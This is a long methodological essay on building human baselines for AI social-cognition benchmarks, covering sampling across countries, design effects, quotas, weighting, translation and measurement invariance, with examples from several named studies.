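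Lei and colleagues describe their 1,017 participants as demographically diverse. The numbers of men and women were nearly equal, but the participants were mostly young, with a mean age of 23.65 and a standard deviation of 6.44 years. At most about 24 of them can have been 65 or older, whatever the exact distribution of ages. The sample is large enough to make the 35 per cent a precise estimate for young, mostly Chinese adults, but we can't infer from it how often pensioners in China or Canada would punish. Testing another thousand people of the same kind wouldn't change that. The researchers acknowledge that the imbalance between countries limits cross-cultural comparison.

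#### Three students and the "best human"

*PERSO* shows how much it can matter whether a model is compared with the average person or the best one. In one task, the test-taker sees two replies to a post and picks the one that changed the writer's mind. The three students scored 40, 65 and 75 per cent. The best model, Qwen-3.5-397B, scored 76, which was 16 points above the students' average but only one point above their best. In another task, which asks what the writer will believe after reading a reply, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83 per cent, above the human average of 70 but below the best score of 85.

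The "best human" scores here come from two students. One was best at picking the persuasive reply, and the other was best at predicting beliefs, emotions and intentions. A model that has to beat the top score on every task is therefore held to a standard that no single student met.

The scores are also too rough to support fine distinctions. The models judged all 200 pairs of replies, but each student judged only 20, so a single answer changed a student's score by five percentage points. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that three participants are too few for reliable comparisons. All three were also computer science students with experience in language technology, so they were not typical of people who argue.

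#### Checking an item is not the same as taking the test

People who review test items check whether the wording is clear and the answer key is right. They may discuss the item or see information that a test-taker doesn't get, so their agreement can't serve as a human score. ToMBench reports that its developers agreed on 99.4 per cent of answers after discussion, about 14 percentage points above the students' score. In *PERSO*, the three students took the test first and later checked a sample of the questions. During the check they could see the writer's actual reply, so they could read the writer's state of mind from it instead of predicting it.

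Kim and colleagues also had reviewers check the LUDIUS scenarios and three annotators check the AI judge that scores some of the robot's replies. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators on about 90 per cent of the points compared. This is evidence that the scoring is sound, but it doesn't show how often a person in the robot's place would do the right thing.

Without that figure, the results are difficult to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, passed 83.5 per cent of the 750 scored episodes. Six models averaged 87 per cent on episodes that test memory and personalization but only 66 per cent on those that test theory of mind. Kim and colleagues infer that models can retrieve what they know about people without being able to reason about what those people believe. They may be right, but the theory-of-mind episodes may also be harder for people too, and a human baseline could help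 distinguish these explanations.

### What developers should report about participants

Readers can judge a baseline only if they know who took part. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore requires developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also give statistics on the participants' performance, explain how the researchers elicited it, and describe any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison.

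The standard's creators consulted 23 experts and wrote it for chemical and biological tests. They expect it could be extended fairly easily to fields such as cybersecurity, but social cognition would need some additions. A virologist's nationality should make little difference to whether she can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, but age, country and language can change the answer to an item about manners. A developer should therefore report them as well.

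*STREAM* also covers only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. *PERSO* gives each participant's scores, field of study and number of questions, which is more than many larger studies provide, but its baseline is three students.

Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently, and the group then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports. The other seven, such as including an example question, were met by none. Individual tests were covered less fully. Claude Opus 4's report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria for any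 test, and Gemini's no more than 5 of 19. For o3, Reed and colleagues give two examples, 11 of 20 and 8 of 22.

The reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 included human scores for a test of practical virology, but Gemini's report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six tests in Gemini's report, the model scored higher than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

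The researchers point out a flaw in even this comparison. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. Some of Gemini's advantage on this test may come from the easier format, so a developer has to report how the two versions of the test differed as well as who took them.

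## How is a sample recruited in several countries?

How many countries researchers need to recruit in depends on which people they want to make claims about. A bank with customers only in Spain and Mexico needs to know how people in those two countries interpret the secret loan, so it can recruit only there. A developer whose chatbot has users everywhere wants to compare the chatbot with people in general, so each country it tests has to represent others that it leaves out.

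Psychologists have often drawn conclusions about people in general from studies of people in a few rich countries. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called these participants WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68 per cent of participants came from the United States and 96 per cent from Western industrialized countries, which had 12 per cent of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

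Henrich and colleagues accept two reasons for generalizing from a sample drawn only from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. The first is evidence that people vary little in the ability being studied, but few benchmark-makers have tested their items in enough countries to know how much the answers vary. The second is that the sample lies near the middle of the human range, but in the comparisons they reviewed, on subjects such as fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning, WEIRD participants were often at the extremes.

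Psychology research has become less Western since then, mostly through publications from China, but Africa and Latin America are still severely underrepresented, according to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023. Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together accounted for 8.7 per cent of the samples. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* reports that 9 per cent of samples in the journal *Psychological Science* were non-Western in early 2023, about the same as in 2014 and 2017.

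### Choosing countries for cultural spread

Researchers can most easily add countries where they have colleagues, where a recruitment company already operates or where people read English. A sample from Britain, Canada and Australia needs no translation, but it may add little to what a British sample alone would show.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked at how well AI safety datasets cover the world. In these datasets, people rate whether a text, image or conversation is harmful, which is often a social judgement. The researchers searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that gave both the raters' geographical background and their demographic details.

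| Dataset | What people rated | Number of raters | Where the raters came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | Residents of the UK and US, born in ten or more countries |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | Ten or more countries |
| PRISM | Conversations with chatbots | about 1,300 | Ten or more countries |
| DICES-990 | Conversations with chatbots | 119 | US and India |
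| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | Ten or more countries, but 97% from one cultural zone |
| D3 | Offensive language | about 4,300 | Ten or more countries |
| CREHate | Toxic language | about 1,000 | Australia, UK, US, Singapore and South Africa |
| Severity | How serious various harms are | about 1,400 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, US and Vietnam |

A count of countries can overstate how culturally diverse a sample is. NLPositionality has raters from many countries, but nearly all of them belong to one cultural zone. To measure cultural diversity more directly, Saakyan and colleagues used the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes based on their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression"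 values. The eight datasets had few raters from traditional countries with self-expression values or from secular countries with survival values.

The researchers then estimated how often leaving out a quadrant would matter. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if most people in one quadrant would probably call it unsafe while the other quadrants would call it safe. One example is an online comment criticising the Roman Catholic Church for being slow to change. All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. In most of the datasets they could test, roughly 10 per cent of items were culturally sensitive.

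That estimate is rough because a quadrant needed only three raters to count, and the researchers flagged an item if it was more likely than not to be sensitive. When they required a probability above 70 per cent, the share fell to about 3 per cent. Still, a researcher who recruits in only one quadrant cannot tell which items are sensitive.

A sensible plan is therefore to recruit from at least two countries in each of the four quadrants. With only one, researchers can't tell whether an unusual result reflects the quadrant or the country. The map is also crude. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that a single quadrant can contain countries with traditions as different as Confucianism and Orthodox Christianity. Participants in every country should also answer the same items. CulturalFrames gave each culture its own set, so researchers can't compare how two cultures judged the same image. Using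 the same items means translating them, however, which can change what they measure.

Researchers also have to decide which country each participant represents. Saakyan and colleagues recommend using the country where someone was born or has lived longest, because a recent immigrant may not yet share the norms of the new country.

### How much people differ within a country

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) examined how far nationality explains people's views. They used the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 of its questions about values and opinions to ten AI models and measured how closely each person's answers matched each model's.

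To score the match on a question, the researchers divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person chooses option 2 of 5 and the model chooses option 4, the match is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The researchers averaged this over all the questions that every model had answered. The average person's score ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, possibly in part because it tends to choose the middle of the scale, which is never far from anyone's answer.

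Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09 between them. The largest gap between social groups was 0.05, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People with more education and more comfortable incomes also matched the models better. Some of the religious gap may reflect differences between countries, since Sweden is historically Protestant and Bulgaria Orthodox. But the mix of social groups in each country explains little of the gap between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give all countries a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics, the countries remained almost as far apart.

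Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics raised this to between 28 and 43 per cent. More than half of the variation was therefore not explained by country, education, religion or any other characteristic the researchers had. Saakyan and colleagues found even more individual variation in safety ratings. Cultural zone and demographic characteristics each accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences between raters on average.

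These studies measured opinions and safety ratings, so they don't show how much Swedes and Bulgarians would differ in recognizing manipulation. How much country matters also depends on the questions. On a subset of 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less for most models than on the full set, which includes political and social issues. Items about manners might resemble the political questions more, while false-belief stories might resemble neither group, since nearly all adults get them right.

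### How many countries?

People in the same country share laws, schools and habits, so their answers tend to resemble each other. If researchers want to describe people in general, the hundredth participant from Sweden therefore adds less information than the first participant from Kenya. The design effect measures this loss as the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. If each country supplies m participants, it is

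1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in scores that lies between countries. The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by the design effect. It is the number of independently sampled people who would give an equally precise average.

Suppose that a researcher can afford 2,000 participants, that the ICC is 0.05 and that 75 per cent of people give the keyed answer to the secret-loan item. The researcher could test 200 people in each of ten countries or 50 people in each of forty:

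| | 10 countries of 200 | 40 countries of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95 | 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 |
| Effective sample size | about 183 | about 580 |
| 95% margin of error for people in general | about ±6.3 points | about ±3.5 points |
| 95% margin of error for a single country | about ±6 points | about ±12 points |

Spreading the same 2,000 people across forty countries roughly triples the effective sample size for describing people in general, but makes the results for any single country much less precise. Testing more people in the original ten countries would hardly help, because the effective sample size could never exceed 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200.

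The design effect in this form matters only when researchers generalize beyond the countries they chose. The bank with customers in Spain and Mexico needs estimates for only those two countries, so the difference between them doesn't make its estimates less certain. If it tests 1,000 randomly chosen people in each country, its effective sample size is 1,000 in each.

An ICC of 0.05 may be too low for some tests. In the Ghent study, country explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation, which is a similar measure. Those shares are probably higher than they would be for a single item, because averaging over dozens of questions cancels out some of the differences between individuals, but most benchmarks also report averages over many items. With an ICC of 0.15, the effective sample size would be only about 65 for the ten countries and 240 for the forty. A pilot study in several countries can give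 a rough estimate of the ICC before the main study.

The formula also assumes that researchers drew the countries at random, which almost never happens. Forty countries with good internet access and active universities are still a poor sample of the world, and the margin of error in the table doesn't include the bias from choosing them this way.

### Where to find participants

#### Random samples of the population

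The best way to represent a country's adults is to draw names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Some companies use this method to recruit panels of people who agree to answer further surveys. The European Social Survey also uses random sampling. It aims to cover everyone aged 15 or over in a private household, so it leaves out people in care homes, in prison or without a home. In practice it also misses people who don't open the door or refuse to take part.

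Random sampling is expensive, and many countries have no panel of this kind, but researchers can sometimes reuse existing survey answers. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws on 481,629 records from the International Social Survey Programme, covering more than 30 countries. Most of its experiments used a smaller version with 500 respondents for each of ten topics. The respondents for each topic came from 25 to 39 countries, an average of only about 13 to 20 people per country. A sample of this size may be enough for an overall score, but it gives little information about any single country.

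Existing surveys mostly ask for opinions, so they rarely contain items like the secret loan. The surveys' questions and results may also be in models' training data. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because they suspected that the more famous World Values Survey was in that data.

#### Volunteer panels

Volunteer panels, also called opt-in panels, are cheaper and faster. People sign up to take paid studies, as they do on Prolific, and researchers invite those who fit the study's criteria. The panel leaves out anyone who has no internet access or has never heard of the panel, and many people who would not bother to sign up.

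This is a particular problem for an item about an online friend. A 75-year-old who regularly takes part in paid online studies is probably more used to dealing with strangers online than most people that age. Recruiting enough 75-year-olds corrects the sample's age distribution, but it still leaves out the people who are least familiar with the internet and perhaps most likely to trust such a friend.

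#### Networks of universities

Laboratories in different countries can each recruit participants for the same study, as in the Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of psychology laboratories. Local researchers know the language and the rules, and they can reach countries that commercial panels cover poorly. But they often recruit their own students. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* uses data from 6,665 people at 41 universities in 35 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru and Uganda. The mean age was 21.6, and 63 per cent were women. The sample consists mainly of young people at universities, who may be more alike across countries than their parents are. A network can avoid this problem by asking each laboratory to recruit a set number of people from outside the university.

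#### Open websites and the Moral Machine

An open website can attract far more people than any of these methods. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors chose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes failed, for example three elderly pedestrians or three passengers. The site was available in ten languages, and visitors could share a summary of their choices on social media. It collected nearly 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

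The researchers used this method because they judged it close to impossible to test so many dilemmas on representative samples in so many countries. They varied nine factors at once, such as the characters' ages and whether they were crossing legally, which gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

The disadvantage is that the participants selected themselves. Only 586,000 gave demographic information, and 27 per cent of those were women, according to the study's *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018). The country-level analysis covered 130 countries, with between 101 and 448,125 participants in each. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, "tech-savvy" people who are interested in driverless cars.

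As with FairMindSim, a huge sample gives a precise estimate only for people like the participants. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, with a standard error of less than 0.1 points. That standard error doesn't account for the difference between visitors and everyone else, which could be many times larger.

Awad and colleagues offer several reasons to trust their results. Countries with similar cultures gave similar answers, and the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its participants' choices tended to differ from those of Americans. None of the six personal characteristics they examined, including gender, age and education, reversed the direction of a preference. These checks are good evidence that the differences between countries are real, but weaker evidence about the size of each preference. If young men were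 overrepresented everywhere, their views could shift every country's figure in the same direction and leave the order of the countries unchanged.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), a later study from the same group, analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas. Preferences followed the same overall pattern in every country, but their strength varied considerably. A human baseline depends on the strength of preferences as well as their direction.

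#### Simulated participants

Some researchers ask a language model to answer as if it were a 31-year-old Australian woman with a high-school education, for example. This costs almost nothing, but the results so far have been poor. On *SocioBench*, the best models chose the same answer as the real person about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for random guessing. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares simulated answers with those of 685 European Social Survey respondents per country and finds almost no relationship within countries. Saakyan and colleagues tried to use models to predict how each cultural quadrant would rate an item. On D3, which has ratings from all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labels every item unsafe.

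All these studies used small or older models, so current ones might do better. But even if they did, using them to simulate people for a human baseline would mean comparing one model with another, and the researcher still wouldn't know how people would do. Models can be more useful for choosing items. Saakyan and colleagues found that a small model trained on past ratings could help identify items on which cultures disagree, so researchers could spend more of their recruitment budget on those.

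### Setting quotas

A quota is a target number of participants from a particular group, such as 40 people aged 65 or over in a sample of 200. Once the quota is filled, the researchers stop accepting people from that group. Quotas are especially important in comparisons between countries, because the same recruitment method can attract different people in each. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, researchers recruited English and Chinese participants through Prolific and snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know. The Chinese participants were younger, more educated and more often women. The researchers doubt that this explains the cultural differences they found, but matching quotas would have made the two samples more similar.

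Samples need quotas for more than age and gender. The Ghent results suggest adding education and income, and religion where researchers can safely ask about it. Saakyan and colleagues recommend quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and cultural quadrant, but none of the eight datasets they examined had all four. D3 came closest, with age and gender balanced within each cultural zone.

Researchers can meet separate quotas for age and education and still miss an important group. Suppose a sample of 200 must include 40 people aged 65 or over and 40 people who left school early. The researchers could fill both quotas without recruiting anyone who belongs to both groups, even though such people may be common in the population. Combined quotas prevent this by setting a target for each combination of age and education. They take longer to fill, so researchers usually have to limit them to two or three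 characteristics.

The same rule can also have different effects in different countries. If 90 per cent of adults in one country and 40 per cent in another have finished upper secondary school, DeepMind's education requirement would include almost everyone in the first country but only a relatively privileged minority in the second. A difference between the two countries' scores could then come from the rule itself. When researchers want to compare whole populations, they should set quotas that match each country's census.

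### Pay, ethical approval and distressing items

The same payment would attract different people in countries with different wages. Six dollars for a half-hour test is half an hour's pay where the minimum wage is twelve dollars an hour, but three hours' pay where it is two dollars. In the poorer country, it might make people feel unable to refuse an unpleasant task. It could also encourage people to lie about who they are. Saakyan and colleagues note that crowdworkers with more than one nationality may report the one that earns them the most, which is one reason they prefer to use country of birth.

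Researchers should set the hourly rate in relation to local wages and never below the local minimum wage. They should calculate the total payment from how long the test takes in each language, since a translation can be longer than the original. Some people will object that participants in poorer countries do the same work for less money. One compromise is to pay everyone roughly the same in local purchasing power, and to pay more wherever that falls short of a decent local wage.

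An ethics committee should approve the study before recruitment starts. Approval at the lead researcher's university may not be enough, because other countries have their own rules on consent, privacy and payment. A committee at the University of Melbourne approved the 41-university study, and the researchers also followed the guidelines of each country involved.

Many safety-relevant items describe fraud, bullying, abuse or suicidal despair, and some participants will have experienced these things. Researchers should describe this content beforehand, specifically enough for people to decide whether to take part. Participants should be able to skip an item or stop without losing their pay, and researchers should give them details of a helpline that operates in their country and language.

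These protections can change the sample. Someone who has lost money to an online friend may stop at the item about a secret loan, and people with that experience might have answered it differently from others. Researchers should not weaken the warning for this reason, but they should record how many people leave, at which item and in which country. If 2 per cent stop in one country and 20 per cent in another, the remaining samples may not be comparable. The Moral Machine's users withdrew from about 44,000 of 2.86 million completed sessions, and the researchers did not collect their reasons.

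Detailed quotas create a privacy risk too. A sample of 50 people from a small country may include only one 70-year-old woman with a doctorate and a minority religion, and someone who knows her could identify her answers. Publishing broad age bands and leaving out rare combinations of traits reduces this risk.

### Weighting the answers

Quotas rarely fill perfectly, so researchers often correct the sample afterwards by counting some participants more than others. If people aged 65 or over make up 20 per cent of a country's adults but only 10 per cent of the sample, each of them counts twice, and each younger participant counts slightly less than once.

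Weighting works badly when few people from a group took part, as with the two dozen or fewer older people in FairMindSim. To represent a fifth of the population, each of them would have to count at least eight times, and a few unusual people could change the result. Weighting also can't make up for differences that nobody measured. If the older participants all use the internet every day, counting them more often still leaves out older people who use it less.

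Researchers who want a single figure for several countries also have to decide how much weight to give each country. Suppose people score an average of 85 per cent in a small country and 70 per cent in one with four times as many people. If both countries count equally, the human average is (85 + 70) ÷ 2 = 77.5 per cent. If they are weighted by population, it is (1 × 85 + 4 × 70) ÷ 5 = 73 per cent. A model that scores 75 per cent is therefore below the human average with equal weights but above it with population weights.

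The equal average describes the typical country, while the population-weighted average describes the typical person across the two countries. Wightman and colleagues weighted respondents within each country to make the national samples more representative, but they didn't weight countries by population because they didn't want the largest ones to dominate the results. That choice suits a study of how countries differ, but a claim about how a model compares with people in general needs population weights. Without them, each person in the small country counts four times as much as each person in the large one.

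A developer may also be able to weight each country by its share of the developer's users. If three-quarters of them live in the small country, the human average becomes 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 70 = 81.25 per cent, and the model is more than six points below it.

Unequal weights also make the average less precise. If researchers tested 200 people in each of two countries, weights of 1 and 4 would reduce the 400 participants to an effective sample of about 294. Researchers who plan to use population weights can avoid most of this loss by recruiting more people in the larger country. They should also choose the weights before they see the model's score, because otherwise they could pick weights that put the model above or below the human average, whichever they prefer.

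## Does a scenario measure the same thing in every country?

Suppose that 80 per cent of participants in one country say the secret loan most likely shows manipulation, but only 60 per cent in another. Even if researchers sampled both countries well, they can't conclude that people in the first are better at recognizing manipulation. The item may work differently in the second country, for reasons such as these:

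- The translator used a word for "secret" that sounds more like "discreet".
- Few older people there have online friends, so participants find the situation strange.
- Parents there rarely discuss money with their children, so keeping a loan from a daughter seems normal.
- People there tend to avoid definite answers, so more of them choose "Cannot tell".

### The same two tests in twelve countries

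Clinicians use tests of social cognition to help diagnose conditions such as dementia and autism, and most of these tests come from Western countries. For *Does culture shape our understanding of others' thoughts and emotions?* (2022), Quesque, Coutrot and colleagues gave two widely used examples of these tests to 587 healthy people in England, Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Russia, China, Canada, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia. In one test, from Britain, participants decide whether a character in a short scene commits a faux pas. In the other, from the United States, they name the emotions on photographed faces.

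After the researchers controlled for age, gender and education, differences between countries accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variance in scores on both tests. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the earlier example of 2,000 people in ten countries would have an effective sample size of about 49.

*Questioning the Universal Application of Neurocognitive Tests*, a press release from Inserm, the French medical research institute that led the study, gives results for individual items. All the English participants thought it a faux pas to mistake a customer for a waiter, but only 65 per cent of the Canadians did. All the English participants considered it normal to give up a bus seat for an elderly person, while 21 per cent of the Chinese participants thought it a faux pas. Most Canadians and Brazilians confused fear with surprise, which the English and Argentinians hardly ever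 did. With about 49 people per country on average, each percentage could easily be off by ten points or more, but a gap of 35 points is too large to be explained by chance.

If a benchmark based its answer key on the English answers, a third of the Canadians would be marked wrong about the waiter. They may have missed the customer's embarrassment, or they may have noticed it and thought the mistake too trivial to count. Only the first would be a failure of social cognition, but both would get the same score.

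Quesque and colleagues report that they could separate the effect of nationality from translation problems. Countries that share a language help with this, and four of the twelve are Spanish-speaking. Inserm suggests that a test favours people who know the culture it comes from, which fits the English participants' top score on the British faux pas test. However, English participants also scored highest on the American emotion test in *The impact of culture on neuropsychological performance*, an earlier analysis of 573 participants by Quesque, Coutrot and colleagues (2020), so a home advantage may not be the whole explanation. That analysis attributed only 14 per cent of the variance in faux pas scores to country, compared with about a quarter in the published study, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

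### Translating an item

Large surveys such as the European Social Survey use teams of translators. The process has five steps, which would work like this for the secret loan:

1. **Translate.** Two translators work separately. If one writes "boyfriend" for "online friend" and the other writes "acquaintance", the original was ambiguous.
2. **Review.** The translators compare their versions with someone who knows what the item is meant to test.
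3. **Adjudicate.** One person settles the remaining disagreements.
4. **Pretest.** A few local people answer the item and explain in their own words what the friend wants. This can show that they imagine a bank loan, or that they find the situation absurd.
5. **Document.** The team records its choices, so that anyone who later finds an odd result can check whether the wording might explain it.

In back-translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original turns the translation back into the original language, and the researchers compare the two texts. This catches missing sentences, reversed negatives and other plain mistakes, and it lets researchers check a translation into a language they can't read. But a clumsy, word-for-word translation can easily pass. The French word *manipulation* can also mean the handling of goods or equipment, and it would come back as "manipulation" even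 if French readers had understood it that way. A good back-translator may also repair a bad sentence without noticing. Back-translation is therefore a useful extra check but a poor substitute for a pretest.

Translators also have to decide how much of the story to change. A literal translation keeps the scenario the same but may leave in an institution that local people don't know, such as a school counsellor. An adaptation replaces the counsellor with whoever a worried pupil would go to in that country. The team should keep the details that the item is meant to test and adapt the others. In the secret loan, the currency and the messaging app can change, but the request for secrecy has to stay because it is one of the two main clues. Every change also adds a possible explanation for a difference in results between countries. Researchers can avoid some of these changes by writing items with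 colleagues in several countries from the start and dropping stories that make sense in only one of them.

#### SocialEval in Chinese and English

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in Chinese and English, shows how hard it is to interpret a difference between two language versions. Hired screenwriters wrote its 153 branching stories in Chinese. The test-taker plays the main character and chooses what to say at each turning point to try to reach a goal, such as escaping a bully. In separate multiple-choice questions, the test-taker picks the remark that shows a particular social ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated everything into English, and professional translators accepted 97 per cent of the translation.

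The human baseline comes from twenty graduate students, who each did 14 stories and 160 questions. The best models were from 2024 and early 2025.

| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Goals reached, average person | 61.8% | 55.2% |
| Goals reached, best model | 47.1% | 45.7% |
| Ability questions, average person | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| Ability questions, best model | 77.6% | 75.5% |

People scored nearly 15 points higher than the best model at reaching goals in Chinese, but less than 10 points higher in English. The paper reports these gaps as relative differences of 23.8 and 17.2 per cent. Someone who read only the English results would think that models had come much closer to people.

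Chen and colleagues conclude that both people and models differ significantly between the two languages, but they ran the significance test only on the models. The human difference of 6.7 points could easily be chance. Even if all twenty students did 14 stories in each language, giving 280 attempts per language, a difference of up to about eight points would be within the usual margin of error. It is also unclear whether the same students worked in both languages; if not, the two groups may have differed in skill.

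The models' scores are more informative, because the same models took both versions. All 19 models in the main results scored lower in English on both tasks, including American models that presumably saw far more English than Chinese in training. This suggests the English items are harder, perhaps because the translation lost some hints or because the stories still follow Chinese customs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some cultural differences may remain. The translators' approval shows that the English text is faithful to the Chinese, but it may still be harder.

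### Habits in using a rating scale

Many social items ask for a rating instead of a choice, and people use rating scales differently. Two people who find the friend's request equally and extremely suspicious may rate it 5 and 4 out of 5, because one of them never uses the ends of a scale. Psychologists call such habits response styles. If a style is more common in one country than in another, the resulting gap in ratings can look like a difference of opinion.

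Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) faced this problem on a large scale in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*. They showed 22,863 people, most of them students, ten scenarios in which someone might be breaking a norm, such as by singing in a library or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was from 0 to 5. They then rated four responses: making an angry remark, gossiping about the person, avoiding them in future and doing nothing. The survey ran in 30 languages, with independent translation and back-translation.

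The researchers shifted all 50 of each participant's ratings by the same amount, so that everyone had the same average. If the average across all participants were 2.5 and one person averaged 3.5, they would subtract 1 from each of that person's ratings. This removes a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings but preserves how they ranked the items.

Some people may find most things more acceptable than others do, and the correction removes that difference too. It also makes unrelated ratings look slightly opposed, as Eriksson and colleagues point out. It doesn't adjust for people who avoid the ends of the scale. A person who uses only 2 and 3 can have the same average as one who uses only 0 and 5, so the correction would leave the difference between them unchanged. Dividing each person's ratings by their spread would deal with this, but it would also hide real differences in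 how strongly people feel.

Multiple-choice items have no scale ends to favor or avoid, although cautious people can still be drawn to "Cannot tell". Models have response styles too. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, tends to choose the middle of the scale. Such a model could seem to share the views of a country whose people also favor the middle, even if their reasons for doing so were quite different from the model's.

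### Three levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the property that a test measures the same thing on the same scale in different groups. Researchers check it on a set of items that are supposed to measure one ability. Suppose that participants rate from 0 to 10 how manipulative each of several requests is, and that people with more skill give the manipulative ones higher ratings. For each item and country, the expected rating is

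*a* + *b* × skill

where *a* is the starting point and *b* is how much the rating rises with each extra unit of skill. Researchers can't observe skill directly, so they infer it from how the answers to the items vary together. They then test how much of this pattern is the same in each country:

| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | Only the general structure of the test |
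| Metric | Also each item's *b* | Relationships, such as how much skill rises with age |
| Scalar | Also each item's *a* | Average scores |

Suppose the rating on the loan item equals 2 + 1 × skill in one country and 1 + 1 × skill in another. Two people with a skill of 5 would give ratings of 7 and 6, so the second would look less perceptive despite being equally skilled. The item is metrically invariant, because an extra unit of skill adds one point in both countries. Researchers could therefore compare the gap between older and younger people across the two countries. They couldn't compare the countries' average ratings on this item, because the formulas start from different values and scalar invariance fails. If the second country's formula were 1 + 0.5 × skill, the age gaps wouldn't be comparable either, because the same difference in skill would produce half the difference in ratings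 there.

Complete scalar invariance is hard to achieve across many countries. A common compromise is to find some items that work the same way everywhere and use them to put the countries on one scale. This requires several items per ability and usually hundreds of people per country, more than most benchmark studies have tested.

If people in one country rated every item one point lower out of caution, and all the items had the same *b*, the statistics could not distinguish their caution from lower skill. Researchers would need other evidence, such as how the same people rate things that have nothing to do with manipulation.

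Famous questionnaires can fail more basic checks. Eriksson and colleagues included three four-question scales from a survey developed by Geert Hofstede, whose measures of national culture are widely used. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely the answers to a scale's questions correlate. Researchers often want at least 0.7, but across countries all three scales scored below 0.3. One scale was meant to measure individualism, yet countries that scored high on one of its questions did not reliably score high on the others. The researchers dropped their own results for these scales and used Hofstede's published country scores, although some of those are based on old data.

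A developer doesn't always need scalar invariance. The bank with customers in Spain and Mexico can compare its model with Spaniards on the Spanish version and with Mexicans on the Mexican one, as long as both versions measure how well someone recognizes manipulation. The bank needs scalar invariance if it wants to say which country's customers recognize manipulation better, or to combine the two groups into one human average.

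### The secret loan in two countries

An item shows differential item functioning when two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. To detect it, researchers match people from the two groups by their scores on the rest of the test, then compare their answers to the item.

Imagine that in Country A adult children usually help their parents with money, so a request to keep a loan from a daughter is alarming. In Country B, parents consider money a private matter, and the same request sounds ordinary. The key is C, manipulation, and the invented results are as follows:

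| Score on the other items | Share of participants in A | Chose C in A | Share of participants in B | Chose C in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| Middle | 40% | 75% | 40% | 60% |
| High | 10% | 90% | 50% | 75% |

In total, 0.5 × 60 + 0.4 × 75 + 0.1 × 90 = 69 per cent chose C in Country A, and 0.1 × 45 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.5 × 75 = 66 per cent in Country B. At every level of skill, people in Country B were 15 percentage points less likely to choose C. But Country B's participants did better on the rest of the test, so the totals differ by only 3 points and the item seems to work almost equally well in both countries.

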